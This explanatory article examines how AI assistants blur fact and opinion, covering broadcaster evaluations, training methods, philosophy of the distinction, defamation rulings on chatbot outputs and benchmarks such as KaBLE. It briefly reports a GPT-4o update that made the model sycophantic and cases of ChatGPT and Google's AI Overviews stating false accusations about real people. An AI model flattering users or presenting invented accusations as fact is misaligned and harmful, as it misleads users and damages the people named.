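# Fact, Opinion and Framing in the Answers of Language Models

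## What do fact, opinion and framing mean, and how does a language model write an answer?

A language model is a computer program that writes text one word at a time by working out which words are likely to come next. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Claude run on language models, and people consult them about news, medicine, history and politics much as they would an encyclopedia. An encyclopedia's editors decide which sentences can be stated as fact, which need an "according to", and what to leave out. An assistant's answer involves the same choices, but no editor reads it before the user does.

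In late spring 2025 Czech Radio asked Microsoft's Copilot, "What does NATO do?" Copilot replied in part that membership provides "the best security guarantees in modern history". The praise came from an interview with Alexandr Vondra, a politician who was central to the Czech Republic's entry into NATO, according to Radio Prague International's *Alexandr Vondra* (2014). Copilot stated his praise as fact. The Czech journalist who assessed the reply objected that Copilot "takes quotes from the interviewee and transforms them into facts". The assessment was part of the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study in which public broadcasters from 18 countries graded assistants' answers about the news.

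### Four questions inside "fact or opinion?"

Someone who asks whether the NATO sentence is fact or opinion may want to know whether evidence could settle it, whether it is true, whether informed people dispute it, or whether the text identifies whose claim it is. In everyday speech, people treat these as one question, but the answers can easily differ.

Mettler and Mondak (2024), in *Fact-opinion differentiation*, define a statement of fact as one that objective evidence can prove or disprove, and a statement of opinion as one whose assessment depends on personal values and preferences. "The unemployment rate is 3.7%" is a factual claim, while "Unemployment is too high" is an opinion, however good the statistics behind it. Opinions in this sense include any judgement of value, taste or interpretation that evidence alone does not settle. Philosophers have objected that the line is less sharp,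 but the definition classifies most sentences well enough. Under it, Vondra's statement is an opinion. Historians can count the attacks on NATO members and compare them with attacks on other countries, but calling something "best" also requires a standard for weighing safety against cost and obligation, which those counts don't provide.

A factual claim can be false, like Mettler and Mondak's example "2 + 2 = 22". People find this hard to grasp. In a 2019 survey, only 26% of respondents classed "The Earth is between 5,000 and 10,000 years old" as a statement of fact. Mettler and Mondak suspect that many of the others thought that people who believe it are wrong but entitled to their opinion.

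A factual claim can also be contested. When Radio-Canada asked how Donald Trump had calculated his tariffs, Copilot replied that the United States was imposing tariffs equivalent to those of its trading partners. Evidence can settle this claim, since anyone can compare the rates. It was contested because the White House gave this account and, according to the broadcaster's evaluator, several economists had refuted it. The two sides of a contested claim may not be equally well supported, and an answer that gives them equal standing regardless makes a different mistake, called false balance. An opinion also remains an opinion when nearly everyone agrees with it. For example, nearly everyone holds that torturing a child is wrong, but no measurement establishes it. Calling that an opinion sounds dismissive, but the word here describes only the kind of claim it is.

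Attribution means telling the reader whose claim it is. Adding "Alexandr Vondra says that" to the start of the NATO sentence makes the whole sentence a factual claim about what Vondra said, which readers can confirm from the interview, although the judgement inside it remains an opinion. An attribution can also be wrong. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a catalogue of the faults that the broadcasters found, includes a ChatGPT answer that said Volodymyr Zelensky had called the Ukraine minerals deal "balanced and fair", when his economy minister, Yulia Svyrydenko, had said it.

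Side by side, five sentences produce five different sets of answers:

| Sentence | Can evidence settle it? | Is it true? | Do informed people dispute it? | Does it name whose claim it is? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Earth is between 5,000 and 10,000 years old. | Yes | No | No | No |
| US tariffs are equivalent to those of its trading partners. | Yes | No, according to several economists | Yes | No |
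| Torturing a child is wrong. | No | Evidence alone cannot tell | No | No |
| Vondra says that NATO provides the best security guarantees in modern history. | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| NATO provides the best security guarantees in modern history. | No | Evidence alone cannot tell | Yes | No |

An answer can also contain an opinion that came from no source. Replying to the Belgian broadcaster RTBF, ChatGPT wrote that Trump had often used "simplistic, even flawed" methods to set tariff rates. It cited RTBF, which had used neither word and had never expressed that opinion. The broadcasters call this editorialization, meaning that the answer adds a value judgement or point of view that the cited source does not contain. Vondra's opinion, by contrast, was in the source, but the answer did not attribute it to Vondra.

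### Framing

Framing is the choice of what to include, stress, name and compare when stating facts. A yoghurt pot labelled "95% fat-free" and one labelled "5% fat" can hold the same yoghurt, but the first sounds healthier.

The four questions can miss framing because they examine one claim at a time. When the Flemish broadcaster VRT asked ChatGPT whether climate change was getting better, it answered, in part, that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events in 2024. Both numbers are in the source, but ChatGPT left out that only 29 of the 219 events had enough data to assess, and that the 25 were among those 29. A reader of the answer will conclude that climate change worsened about 11% of the events, when the source shows that it worsened 86% of those that scientists could assess. Some hold that framing is unavoidable because every answer has to leave something out, but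 this omission made a strong finding look weak.

### How a language model writes an answer

In pretraining, the first stage, a language model learns to predict the next word across an enormous collection of text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". Early in training, the model's predictions are almost random. After each one, the training procedure slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model, called parameters, and the predictions improve over millions of sentences. The trained model assigns a probability to every possible next word. In this example, the probability is high for "right", lower for "around" and "back", and close to zero for "parliament".

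Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, write the standard training objective as

L(p̂) = E[−log p̂(x)]

Here x is a text from the training collection, p̂(x) is the probability that the model gives it, and E is the average over all such texts. Training lowers L, which means raising the probability of text that people wrote. The formula depends only on this probability, so "NATO has 32 members" and "NATO is the best thing that ever happened to Europe" count in the same way. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper, points out that the statements in pretraining text have no "true/false" labels. They have no "fact/opinion" labels either. The model does meet the signs that writers put around opinions, such as quotation marks, "the minister said" and "in my view", and it can learn that these are common in news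 reports and mostly absent from campaign leaflets.

A model at this stage continues text, and will not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore show it example answers and then begin preference training, which adjusts the model towards answers that human or automated judges rate higher. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the version that relies on human judges. People rank alternative answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to turn such rankings into a score, and further training makes high-scoring answers more probable. The usual assumption about the rankings is the Bradley–Terry model, under which the chance that a judge prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

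P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two answers with equal scores have an even chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises the chance to about 73%. Each answer gets a single number. A judge who dislikes the NATO reply because Vondra's name is missing can only rank it lower, and that ranking looks the same as one from a judge who found the reply dull. A preference for attribution could emerge over many comparisons if the judges have one.

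*The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that judges reward fluency and confidence and mark down answers that admit uncertainty. If so, hedges (words such as "may" that weaken a claim) would lower an answer's score even when the evidence justifies them. This is only a tendency, because developers choose what to reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer among OpenAI's reward signals. According to the same post, an April 2025 update to the GPT-4o model added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal. The model became noticeably more eager to please, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it.

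This training is over by the time a user types a question, but the text the model receives still steers the answer. Some of that text is the system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer or operator places ahead of the question. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the one for Claude's website and apps encourages "discussing topics factually and objectively". That prompt does not apply when other companies' software calls the model directly, so the same Claude model can answer under different instructions. A system prompt can also cover specific topics. The software developer Simon Willison quotes a passage from the Claude Opus 5 system prompt instructing the model to treat a dispute over export controls "like any other current political topic" and give a fair and accurate account instead of personal opinions.

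If the assistant searches for sources, the documents it finds also become part of the model's input, which is called retrieval. The broadcasters asked the assistants to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, and Copilot probably received the Vondra interview that way. An interview page gives the speaker's name in the headline or beside his answers, but the answers don't include phrases like "Vondra believes", so a sentence copied from one looks like any other statement about NATO. This is only a plausible explanation of what went wrong. Retrieval can also hide differences in how reliable sources are. The Finnish broadcaster Yle complained that assistants present material from social media, think tanks and personal blogs alongside established news organisations without showing how far each deserves trust.

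Before replying, many current models write a long stretch of working, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls an internal chain of thought. The program produces both the working and the reply by computing probabilities for the next word, drawing one, adding it to the text and starting again. Because the draw involves chance, the reply is one of many that the model could have given. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to respond only if it knew, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because his birthday is in autumn. Another run of Czech Radio's question might have named Vondra or left out the sentence.

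No step in this sequence labels a sentence as fact or opinion. A system prompt can include an instruction to distinguish them, a retrieved page can have "Opinion" printed at the top, and a chain of thought can include a remark that some line is a politician's view. These are all more text, which makes some next words likelier than others. "According to Vondra" appears in an answer when those words are probable enough at that point. A model may well have learned to tell the two kinds of claim apart from the quotation marks and quoted ministers in its training text, but this has to be tested.

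### Recognition and production

A recognition task gives the model a text and asks for a label. Mettler and Mondak's survey gave people a task of this kind. Respondents chose between two possible answers for each of twelve sentences, and 45.7% of them did no better than guessing. A tester can give a model the same task. In a production task, the model writes its own answer and the tester examines it. The broadcasters used a production task when their journalists asked of each reply, "Is the response clear about what is someone's opinion and what is fact?"

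In a recognition task, the model is given an isolated passage and told that the distinction between fact and opinion matters. When a user asks what NATO does, the question doesn't mention opinions, and the model has to keep track of who said what while also choosing the material and explaining it. A reader then has to judge the answer, whereas labels for a list of sentences can be scored with an answer key.

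Kalai and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect production to be harder, at least where plain errors are concerned. To write a valid answer, a model must in effect judge every candidate answer, where a judge has only one to consider. They imagine a test made up half of valid texts and half of errors, and they turn the model itself into the judge with a simple rule: a text counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. For any model fresh from pretraining they prove that

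err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The left side is the rate of errors in what the model writes, and err_iiv is the rate at which it misjudges test items. The ratio |V|/|E| compares the number of valid texts with the number of possible errors, and δ measures how poorly the model's probabilities match its training text. Both are often small, in which case a model that misjudges 10% of the test would write errors at least about 20% of the time.

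It is unclear how far this carries over to opinions. Kalai and colleagues apply it to falsehoods, but their proof allows any set of texts to count as errors, so the errors could include answers that present an opinion as fact. However, the proof also assumes training text without errors, and the web is full of unattributed opinions. Kalai and colleagues expect flawed training text to raise error rates, which if anything would make models more likely to write such answers. They also define "judging" by the model's probabilities, which may not match its replies when asked directly, so a score on a recognition task cannot simply go into the formula. A model could label Vondra's sentence an opinion every time and still include it in an answer about NATO without attributing it to him.

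## Is there a sharp line between fact and opinion?

To test whether a model can tell fact from opinion, someone has to write an answer key and decide where to draw the line between the two. School materials make this look easy. *The Fact/Opinion Distinction* (2015), by the philosopher John Corvino, quotes a teaching site that defined a fact as "a statement that can be proven true" and an opinion as something that expresses "someone's belief, feeling, view, idea, or judgment".

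Under these definitions, some statements are both facts and opinions. If a man says there is beer in his refrigerator and opens the door to prove it, his statement is a fact because he proved it and an opinion because he believes it. People believe plenty of true things, so belief can't separate opinions from facts. If the refrigerator is empty, his statement can only be an opinion, even though he was simply mistaken about what was inside. What counts as proof also varies with the audience. In Corvino's example, some people accept Anselm's argument for the existence of God as a proof, so "God exists" would be a fact for them and an opinion for everyone else.

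Corvino thinks that people confuse the distinction between fact and opinion with several others, such as the one between belief and reality. He suggests reserving "statement of fact" for claims with objective content and good evidence behind them, and calling the rest opinion. Under that definition, "The Earth is between 5,000 and 10,000 years old" is an opinion because the evidence is against it. In their survey, Mettler and Mondak counted calling it an opinion as an error.

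Corvino would rather drop the distinction, since saying "That's just your opinion" mostly stops conversations. *Facts vs. Opinions* (2022), a paper on teaching ethics, also argues for dropping it, because students who class moral claims as opinions stop arguing about them. In *Fact and Opinion*, Hutchins and Kelley (2023) also find the usual criteria inadequate, but think the distinction still plays an important cultural role. Dropping the words would not help much with generated answers, because a reader of Copilot's sentence about NATO would still need to know that the judgement was Vondra's.

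### Checkability and values

A better test is checkability, or whether evidence could settle the statement, which is the idea behind Mettler and Mondak's definition. Another is the fact–value distinction, which separates statements that describe the world from statements that evaluate it. The two tests usually give the same result. Both, for example, separate the unemployment rate from the complaint that it is too high. They differ on "God created the earth", which evaluates nothing, although it is hard to say what evidence would settle it.

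Moral claims are the hardest to classify. Moral realists think "Genocide is wrong" is true whatever anyone believes, just as "The earth revolves around the sun" is. Anti-realists deny this. Some think the sentence expresses condemnation and describes nothing, and others think people who say it are trying to state a moral fact and fail because there are none. A realist has good reason to object to an answer key that labels "Genocide is wrong" an opinion, like "Wine tastes better than beer". Feser (2010), in *Fact or opinion*, blames such labels on the assumption that whatever empirical science cannot establish is a matter of opinion. He thinks even professional philosophers have trouble justifying that assumption.

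Sorting claims by whether evidence can settle them avoids most of the dispute between moral realists and anti-realists. Few realists expect a measurement to show that genocide is wrong, so both sides can agree that evidence alone doesn't settle the claim, and a model could say so without taking a side. Ethical naturalists are an exception, because they think moral facts are natural facts that people can investigate in something like the ordinary way.

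### Words that describe and evaluate at once

In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Bernard Williams called concepts such as treachery, brutality and courage "thick". Whether they apply depends on the facts, but anyone who uses them also passes judgement. For example, calling a prison guard cruel is a criticism, but it would be false to call him cruel for handing out extra blankets.

Hilary Putnam argued in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002) that the word "cruel" can't be split into a description (he causes great suffering) and an attitude (disapproval). Surgeons caused terrible suffering before anaesthesia, but they were not normally cruel. One could change the description to "suffering without good reason", but "good reason" is another evaluation. Putnam accepted that distinguishing facts from values is useful for some purposes, but he rejected the dichotomy, the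 idea that every statement belongs wholly to one side or the other. Philosophers who defend the split answer that the lack of a neutral word doesn't prove that there is nothing neutral to describe.

A writer can handle "cruel" well without resolving this. The writer can state a checkable claim, such as "The guard withheld food for three days," and attribute "cruel" to the prisoners or to a court. However, a bare list of acts can make an atrocity sound like an administrative matter.

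### Forecasts, causes and definitions

Corvino includes "A Democrat will win the presidency in 2016" among his examples of what people call opinion. The sentence doesn't depend on values, and the election showed it to be false, but that evidence did not exist when he wrote. A forecast like this is a factual claim, and a careful writer gives it a probability and a source.

Conditional forecasts are harder to classify as fact or opinion. A 2018 survey by the Pew Research Center included the statement "Applying additional scrutiny to Muslim Americans would not reduce terrorism in the U.S." Nobody can observe the result unless someone applies the scrutiny. Most respondents called the statement an opinion, and Mettler and Mondak class it as borderline.

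Claims about causes, such as "The policy reduced terrorism," are hard to check because they imply something about what would have happened otherwise. Researchers can often get evidence on that from experiments or from comparisons between places. But people also single out one cause among many, and their values can influence which one they choose. In an experiment reported in *Causal Judgment and Moral Judgment* (2008), Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser described a receptionist who runs out of pens after a professor and an administrative assistant each take one. The department's rules let assistants, but not professors, take pens. Participants were much more willing to say that the professor caused the problem than that the assistant did.

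Other disputes are about where a word starts to apply. Mettler and Mondak's answer key counted "ISIS lost a significant portion of its territory in Iraq and Syria in 2017" as a statement of fact. They now consider it borderline because "significant" has no fixed threshold, but they kept it because ISIS had lost 95% of its territory by the end of that year. If the loss had been 15%, the statement would have been hard to classify. Two people can also agree on the number of fraudulent votes in an election and disagree about whether fraud "undermined" the result. Once they agree on a threshold, evidence can settle the dispute.

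### Disagreements in which nobody is wrong

Suppose Anna says that liquorice is tasty and Ben says that it isn't. They seem to contradict each other, yet neither has made a mistake. Max Kölbel's *Faultless Disagreement* (2004) defines this as a situation in which one person believes a proposition, another believes its negation, and neither is at fault. This is puzzling, because if the proposition is simply true or false, one of them must be wrong.

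If "tasty" just means "tasty to me", Anna can be right to call a dish tasty and Ben can be right to deny it, but then they don't disagree, and Ben's "No, it isn't" is an odd reply. Peter Lasersohn proposed in 2005 that they are talking about the same proposition, whose truth depends on a judge, the person whose taste counts. It is true with Anna as judge and false with Ben. In *Assessment Sensitivity* (2014), John MacFarlane argues that the truth of the claim depends on the taste of whoever is assessing it. This explains why a man who loved fish fingers as a child might now take back his old claim that they were tasty, even though it fitted his taste at the time. Critics doubt that two people can really disagree without either of them being wrong.

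On Lasersohn's account, whether "liquorice is tasty" is true depends on a judge, the person whose taste is in question. An assistant that gives only this sentence as its answer doesn't identify the judge. A language model has never eaten anything, so the taste must be someone else's, and the assistant should specify whose it is.

Linguists test for words of this kind by putting them after "find". "I find liquorice tasty" is natural English, while "I find this table wooden" is not, because "find" needs a word that depends on the speaker's experience or judgement. A model could learn this pattern from text alone, but the pattern is an unreliable test for opinion. "I find him cruel" passes, even though whether he is cruel depends partly on facts about him, and "I find genocide wrong" sounds strange to many people, although "wrong" is plainly evaluative.

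### How courts draw the line

In American defamation law, a speaker is liable only for a false statement of fact, so judges have to classify a disputed sentence as fact or opinion. In *Ollman v. Evans* (1984), a Marxist professor sued two newspaper columnists who had quoted an unnamed colleague as saying that he had "no status within the profession". The federal appeals court in Washington considered four factors: whether the words have a precise common meaning, whether anyone could verify them, the rest of the column, and the broader setting, which here was the opinion page. It ruled that the remark was opinion. Some of the judges dissented, which is understandable because a survey of political scientists would reveal a good deal about a colleague's standing.

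The Supreme Court put more weight on verification in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990). An Ohio sports columnist had written that a high-school wrestling coach lied under oath at a hearing about a brawl. The court held that this claim could be proved true or false, and that there is no separate constitutional exemption for opinion. It pointed out that "In my opinion John Jones is a liar" still implies facts about Jones and can do as much damage as "John Jones is a liar". By the same reasoning, an assistant does not turn an accusation of perjury into an opinion by putting "some would say" in front of it.

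In May 2026, a regional court in Munich ruled claim by claim on two of Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear with its search results (LG München I, 2026). Google's autocomplete had suggested searching for a publishing house together with the German word for "scam". That search produced summaries that began with "Yes" and accused the publisher of dubious practices. The summaries confused the publisher with other companies. The court treated a claim as factual if a party could prove or disprove it. Where description and judgement were inseparable, it treated the whole as opinion if the judgement dominated.

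| Claim about the publisher | How the court classed it | What the court did |
|---|---|---|
| It is connected with certain other companies. | Fact | Banned it as untrue |
| It goes on demanding payment from customers who have paid. | Fact | Banned it, because Google had not shown it to be true |
| It is known for scams or dubious business practices. | Opinion with a factual core | Banned it, because it rested on the false connection |
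| It lures customers into "subscription traps". | Opinion | Banned it, because no facts supported it |
| It works with a particular debt-collection firm. | Fact | Allowed it, because the publisher had not shown it to be untrue |

The fourth classification is debatable, since the claim that customers unknowingly take out paid subscriptions seems about as provable as the claim about repeated payment demands. The classification made little difference to the result, because the court gives an opinion less protection when the facts behind it are false. The court also gave less weight to Google's freedom of expression because the opinion came from an algorithm and was not anyone's conviction. The publisher wanted another ban, on the claim that it sells subscriptions in a dubious way, but the court refused because the summaries never made that claim. Readers might infer it, but the law covers an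 unstated claim only if it is factual and readers can hardly avoid inferring it. Google is challenging the ruling, according to MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026).

### Do readers take a chatbot's output as fact?

American lawsuits over chatbots have raised a different issue, whether a reader would take the output as fact at all. In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights group, and it invented an accusation that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled the group's money. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia, where a statement is defamatory only if a reader could reasonably understand it as "describing actual facts about the plaintiff", as Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains.

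Walters lost in May 2025. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (Goldman, 2025) quotes the court's finding that a reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as "actual facts". ChatGPT carried warnings about errors, and the lawsuit was newer than the model's training data. According to the ABA Journal, ChatGPT had also replied at first that it could not open the link to the lawsuit. The court also ruled against Walters because he had not shown that OpenAI was at fault and because he had no damages to recover.

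The court was deciding how one well-informed reader, Riehl, would have understood the output, and he had established within about an hour and a half that it was false. The court was not calling the output an opinion, since an accusation of embezzlement can readily be checked. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, expects the court's reasoning to become harder to sustain as people come to trust these systems.

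In a January 2026 brief to a federal judge in Illinois, Google argued that ordinary users would not believe that AI Overviews convey facts, because of the disclaimers, as Mealey's *Google* (2026) reports. Judges in Munich rejected a similar argument, that users know not to trust AI blindly, because the summaries made sense on their own and contained no hint that they might be unreliable. The judges added that the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it if everyone had to check every link.

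A Delaware court was also unwilling to apply the Walters reasoning without evidence. The activist Robby Starbuck had sued Google over 22 outputs, several of which accused him of sexual assault, and Google did not contend that the outputs were true. In July 2026 the judge let the case proceed because nobody had yet established which disclaimers readers saw (*Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Adams, 2026). She did not decide whether reasonable readers would believe the outputs. The Munich judges have the better argument when companies offer an assistant as a way of finding things out, because readers cannot use a general warning about mistakes to identify which sentences are wrong or which are somebody's opinion.

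### Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?

Public broadcasters put this question to several assistants in 2025, when Orbán had been prime minister of Hungary for 15 years without a break. It sounds like a request for a yes or a no, but much of the answer consists of claims that anyone could check at the time:

- Orbán's alliance won four elections in a row between 2010 and 2022, each time with about two thirds of the seats. In 2014 it needed only 45% of the vote to do so.
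- He had been prime minister before, and left office after losing the 2002 election.
- In 2011 parliament adopted a new constitution on the votes of his alliance alone.
- From 2020 his government gave itself emergency powers to override laws by decree, citing first the pandemic and then the war in Ukraine.
- International observers reported that the 2022 election was well run, but that the lack of a level playing field marred it.

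The observers' verdict is partly an evaluation, so it needs attribution.

The next step is to choose a definition. If a dictator is a ruler whom no election can remove, Orbán's departure in 2002 counts against the label, although he rewrote the electoral rules after his return. If the word also covers leaders who hold elections but tilt them heavily in their own favour, the case for the label is much stronger. V-Dem, a research institute in Gothenburg that rates political systems, classed Hungary as an "electoral autocracy", which not everyone would equate with dictatorship. Evidence cannot settle which definition to use, but an answer can include the one it relies on.

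Even people who accept all of these facts and the broader definition can still disagree about how unfair an election has to be before voters no longer have a real choice. Calling Orbán a dictator also condemns him, and it groups him with Stalin and Pinochet, which some of his harshest critics would consider unjust. In *Buckley v. Littell* (1976), an American appeals court found "fascist" too imprecise in political debate to count as a statement of fact, and a court would probably treat "dictator" the same way.

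A good answer would therefore state the election results and the decrees as facts, attribute the verdict on fairness to the observers, and explain how the conclusion depends on the definition. A plain "yes" or "no" would hide the choice of definition, and "That is a matter of opinion" would leave out everything that the evidence settles.

So there is a usable line between fact and opinion, but a single sentence often contains both. Asking whether a statement can be checked works well for simple statements, and for complicated ones once someone has split them into parts and defined the terms. A single label per text can't capture this. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, had GPT-5.1 sort the main claims of 2,262 posts on a debating forum into fact, value and policy (claims about what people should do). It labelled 28.0% fact, 44.7% value and 27.3% policy.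 Each post had to get exactly one label, so a post arguing that Orbán is a dictator would have counted as either fact or value, and either label would have been partly wrong. When a model disagrees with an answer key about a sentence like that, the error may be in the key.

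## Can a model tell fact from opinion in a text it is given?

People often fail to tell fact from opinion, even in simple sentences. The Pew Research Center's *Distinguishing Between Factual and Opinion Statements in the News* (2018) reports a survey of 5,035 American adults, who classified five factual claims, five opinions and two borderline statements. Pew asked them to ignore whether a factual claim was accurate and whether they agreed with an opinion. Most people classified at least three statements correctly in each set of five, but random guessing would achieve that for a given set half the time.

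Many of the mistakes followed party lines. Among Democrats, 89% correctly classed "President Barack Obama was born in the United States" as a factual claim, compared with 63% of Republicans. Democrats did worse on the opinion that a $15 minimum wage is "essential for the health of the U.S. economy", which 37% of them called factual, compared with 17% of Republicans. People who called a factual claim an opinion usually disagreed with it, so they may have taken "opinion" to mean little more than "something I don't accept".

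In 2019, Mettler and Mondak asked 2,500 Americans to label twelve statements as fact or opinion, ten of them from Pew and two new. The average score was 59.9%, where guessing would give 50%. Three of the facts and three of the opinions suited each party, so a Democrat who called every statement that suited Democrats a fact and the rest opinions would get six right, the same as the average guesser. To tell partisans from guessers, Mettler and Mondak counted how many answers favoured the respondent's own side. They attribute 26.9% of the overall result to accuracy above chance, 28.5% to partisan error and 44.6% to other errors. Guessing alone would produce a little apparent accuracy and partisanship, but less than half of either figure. Respondents with more education and political knowledge made fewer of the other errors but about as many partisan ones.

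A model's errors could favor one political side. If it called left-wing claims facts and right-wing claims opinions, its total score would not show this, so a tester also has to check which sentences it got wrong.

### Labelling sentences from the news

Computer scientists have a similar task called subjectivity detection. CheckThat!, an annual competition for systems that could help fact-checkers, has included it since 2023. Each system receives sentences from news articles and labels them subjective or objective. *Overview of the CLEF-2025 CheckThat! Lab Task 1 on Subjectivity in News* (Ruggeri, Muti and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 round, which used about 14,000 sentences in nine languages. Most teams entered small models trained for this task, though several also used general models such as GPT and Llama.

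People followed a set of rules to label the sentences in the answer key. They labelled "But the state's budget is nothing like a credit card" subjective, and "The plan incorporates cash payments supplemented by contingent contributions" objective. *CEA-LIST at CheckThat! 2025* (Elbouanani, Dufraisse and colleagues, 2025), a paper by a team that entered the competition, summarises the rules. A quotation counts as objective because the task concerns only the views of the article's author. "Vondra says that NATO provides the best security guarantees in modern history" would therefore be objective, and the same sentence without "Vondra says that" would be subjective, a distinction that a test of missing attribution needs.

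In other respects the labels differ from fact and opinion. Predictions count as subjective, even though many can be checked later. Alam, Struß and colleagues (2025), in *The CLEF-2025 CheckThat! Lab*, also point out that a subjective sentence can convey verifiable facts. "Shamefully, the minister missed four of the six meetings" would count as subjective, although the number is verifiable.

To measure how far the annotators agreed, the organisers used statistics that correct for chance. The simplest, Cohen's kappa, is

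κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of sentences on which two annotators gave the same label and p_e is the share expected if they had labelled at random in the same proportions. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

The organisers scored each system by its F1 score, averaged over the two labels. F1 for a label is 2PR / (P + R), where precision P is the fraction of the sentences given that label that were labelled correctly, and recall R is the fraction of the sentences that should have that label that the system found. The maximum score is 1.

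| Language | Agreement between annotators | Best score | Training sentences supplied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.55 | 0.85 | Yes |
| Romanian | 0.30 | 0.81 | No |
| Italian | 0.53 | 0.81 | Yes |
| English | 0.43 | 0.81 | Yes |
| Polish | Only one annotator | 0.69 | No |
| Arabic | 0.54 | 0.69 | Yes |
| Ukrainian | Only one annotator | 0.64 | No |
| Greek | 0.36 | 0.51 | No |

The Greek score is very low, since tossing a coin would give about 0.44 on the same sentences. A lack of training sentences probably explains part of the drop across languages, but it can't explain the scores for Arabic, which had the largest training set, or Romanian, which had none and still came second.

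The Romanian annotators also agreed least, which makes the high score look even stranger. The organisers collected 300 Romanian sentences, but only 206 are in the test. If the two annotators disagreed only on the missing 94, their observed agreement is 0.69, chance agreement is about 0.56, and kappa is about 0.3, the reported value. The organisers seem to have dropped the sentences that the annotators disagreed on, which would have made the test easier.

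Elbouanani and colleagues also tested how much the annotators' rules help a general model. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.54 when told only to label English sentences as objective or subjective. It used "subjective" far too often, and only 32% of those labels matched the key. Adding the annotators' rules to the prompt raised the score to 0.66, and adding six labelled examples raised it to 0.76. The model was the same each time, so much of its poor first result came from the prompt not explaining what the annotators meant by "subjective". A more elaborate method, in which one model argued that a sentence was subjective, another argued that it was objective and a third decided, scored only 0.77.

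A text can also be more or less opinionated, which two labels can't express. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) used statements from US congressional hearings that people had compared in pairs, choosing the one that was more opinionated and less concerned with facts. The Bradley–Terry model turns such choices into a position on a scale for each statement. When language models in the study rated political texts from 1 to 9, their ratings clustered around a few numbers, and different models agreed only moderately at best. Averaging the nine numbers, weighted by the probability a model gave each, produced better ratings than taking its most likely answer.

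### Do models go by the wording?

A model can label a text correctly for a bad reason, such as the presence of phrases like "I think", which often accompany opinions. A model that relies on these phrases will miss an opinion written in the flat style of a news report, like Copilot's sentence about NATO.

Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025), in *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, found a pattern that may come from a shortcut of this kind. They took 61,514 claims in 30 languages that fact-checking organisations had already rated, and asked five models whether each claim was true or false, with the option of giving no verdict. GPT-3.5 Turbo sorted the claims into those stated as facts and those expressed as opinions. Saju and colleagues checked 50 of its labels and found 48 correct. Every model was less accurate on the claims stated as facts:

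| Model | Accuracy on claims stated as facts | Accuracy on claims expressed as opinions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.8% | 78.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 58.2% | 77.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.8% | 66.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 45.0% | 57.5% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 43.2% | 60.9% |

GPT-4o gave no verdict on 43% of the claims, so its accuracy covers only the rest.

The opinions in the study could be marked true or false because Saju and colleagues had already removed claims that nobody could check. Many of these "opinions" were probably factual claims in opinionated wording. The study therefore tests fact-checking under two styles of wording and offers little evidence on whether the models can recognise an opinion.

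Saju and colleagues suggest that the models rely on surface cues such as tone, formality and plausibility. An indignant rumour may sound false, and often is, but a model can catch a wrong budget figure only if it knows the right one, because the two sound alike. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, and they recommend an experiment. The two groups of claims probably differed in content as well as wording, and the claims stated as facts may have required more obscure knowledge. A better test would present the same claim in both styles, such as "Crime doubled last year" and "It's a disgrace that crime doubled last year", and see whether the model's answer changed.

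### What KaBLE tests

The best-known result in this area comes from KaBLE, a set of 13,000 test questions. In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) inserted each of 1,000 seed sentences, half true and half false, into 13 question templates, one for each task. Some templates ask whether the sentence is true. Others state that someone believes it and then ask whether that person believes it. Others concern what one person knows about another person's knowledge.

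Models had the most trouble with questions about belief. For example, a user who holds a false belief might write, "I believe that the Earth is 8,000 years old. Do I believe that the Earth is 8,000 years old?" The correct answer is yes, because the question is about the user's belief, which the user has just stated. Models answered 54.4% of such questions correctly when the false belief was the user's own, and 80.7% when it belonged to a third person, such as Mary.

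The journal version, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), covers 24 models. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% when the user's belief was true to 64.4% when it was false, and DeepSeek R1's fell from over 90% to 14.4%. Nature Asia's press release of the same title (2025) gives averages for newer models, meaning GPT-4o (May 2024) and those released after it, and for older ones:

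| Measure | Newer models | Older models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in confirming true sentences | 91.1% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy in rejecting false sentences | 91.5% | 71.5% |
| Drop when the user's belief is false instead of true | 34.3% | 38.6% |
| Drop when a third person's belief is false instead of true | 1.6% | 15.5% |

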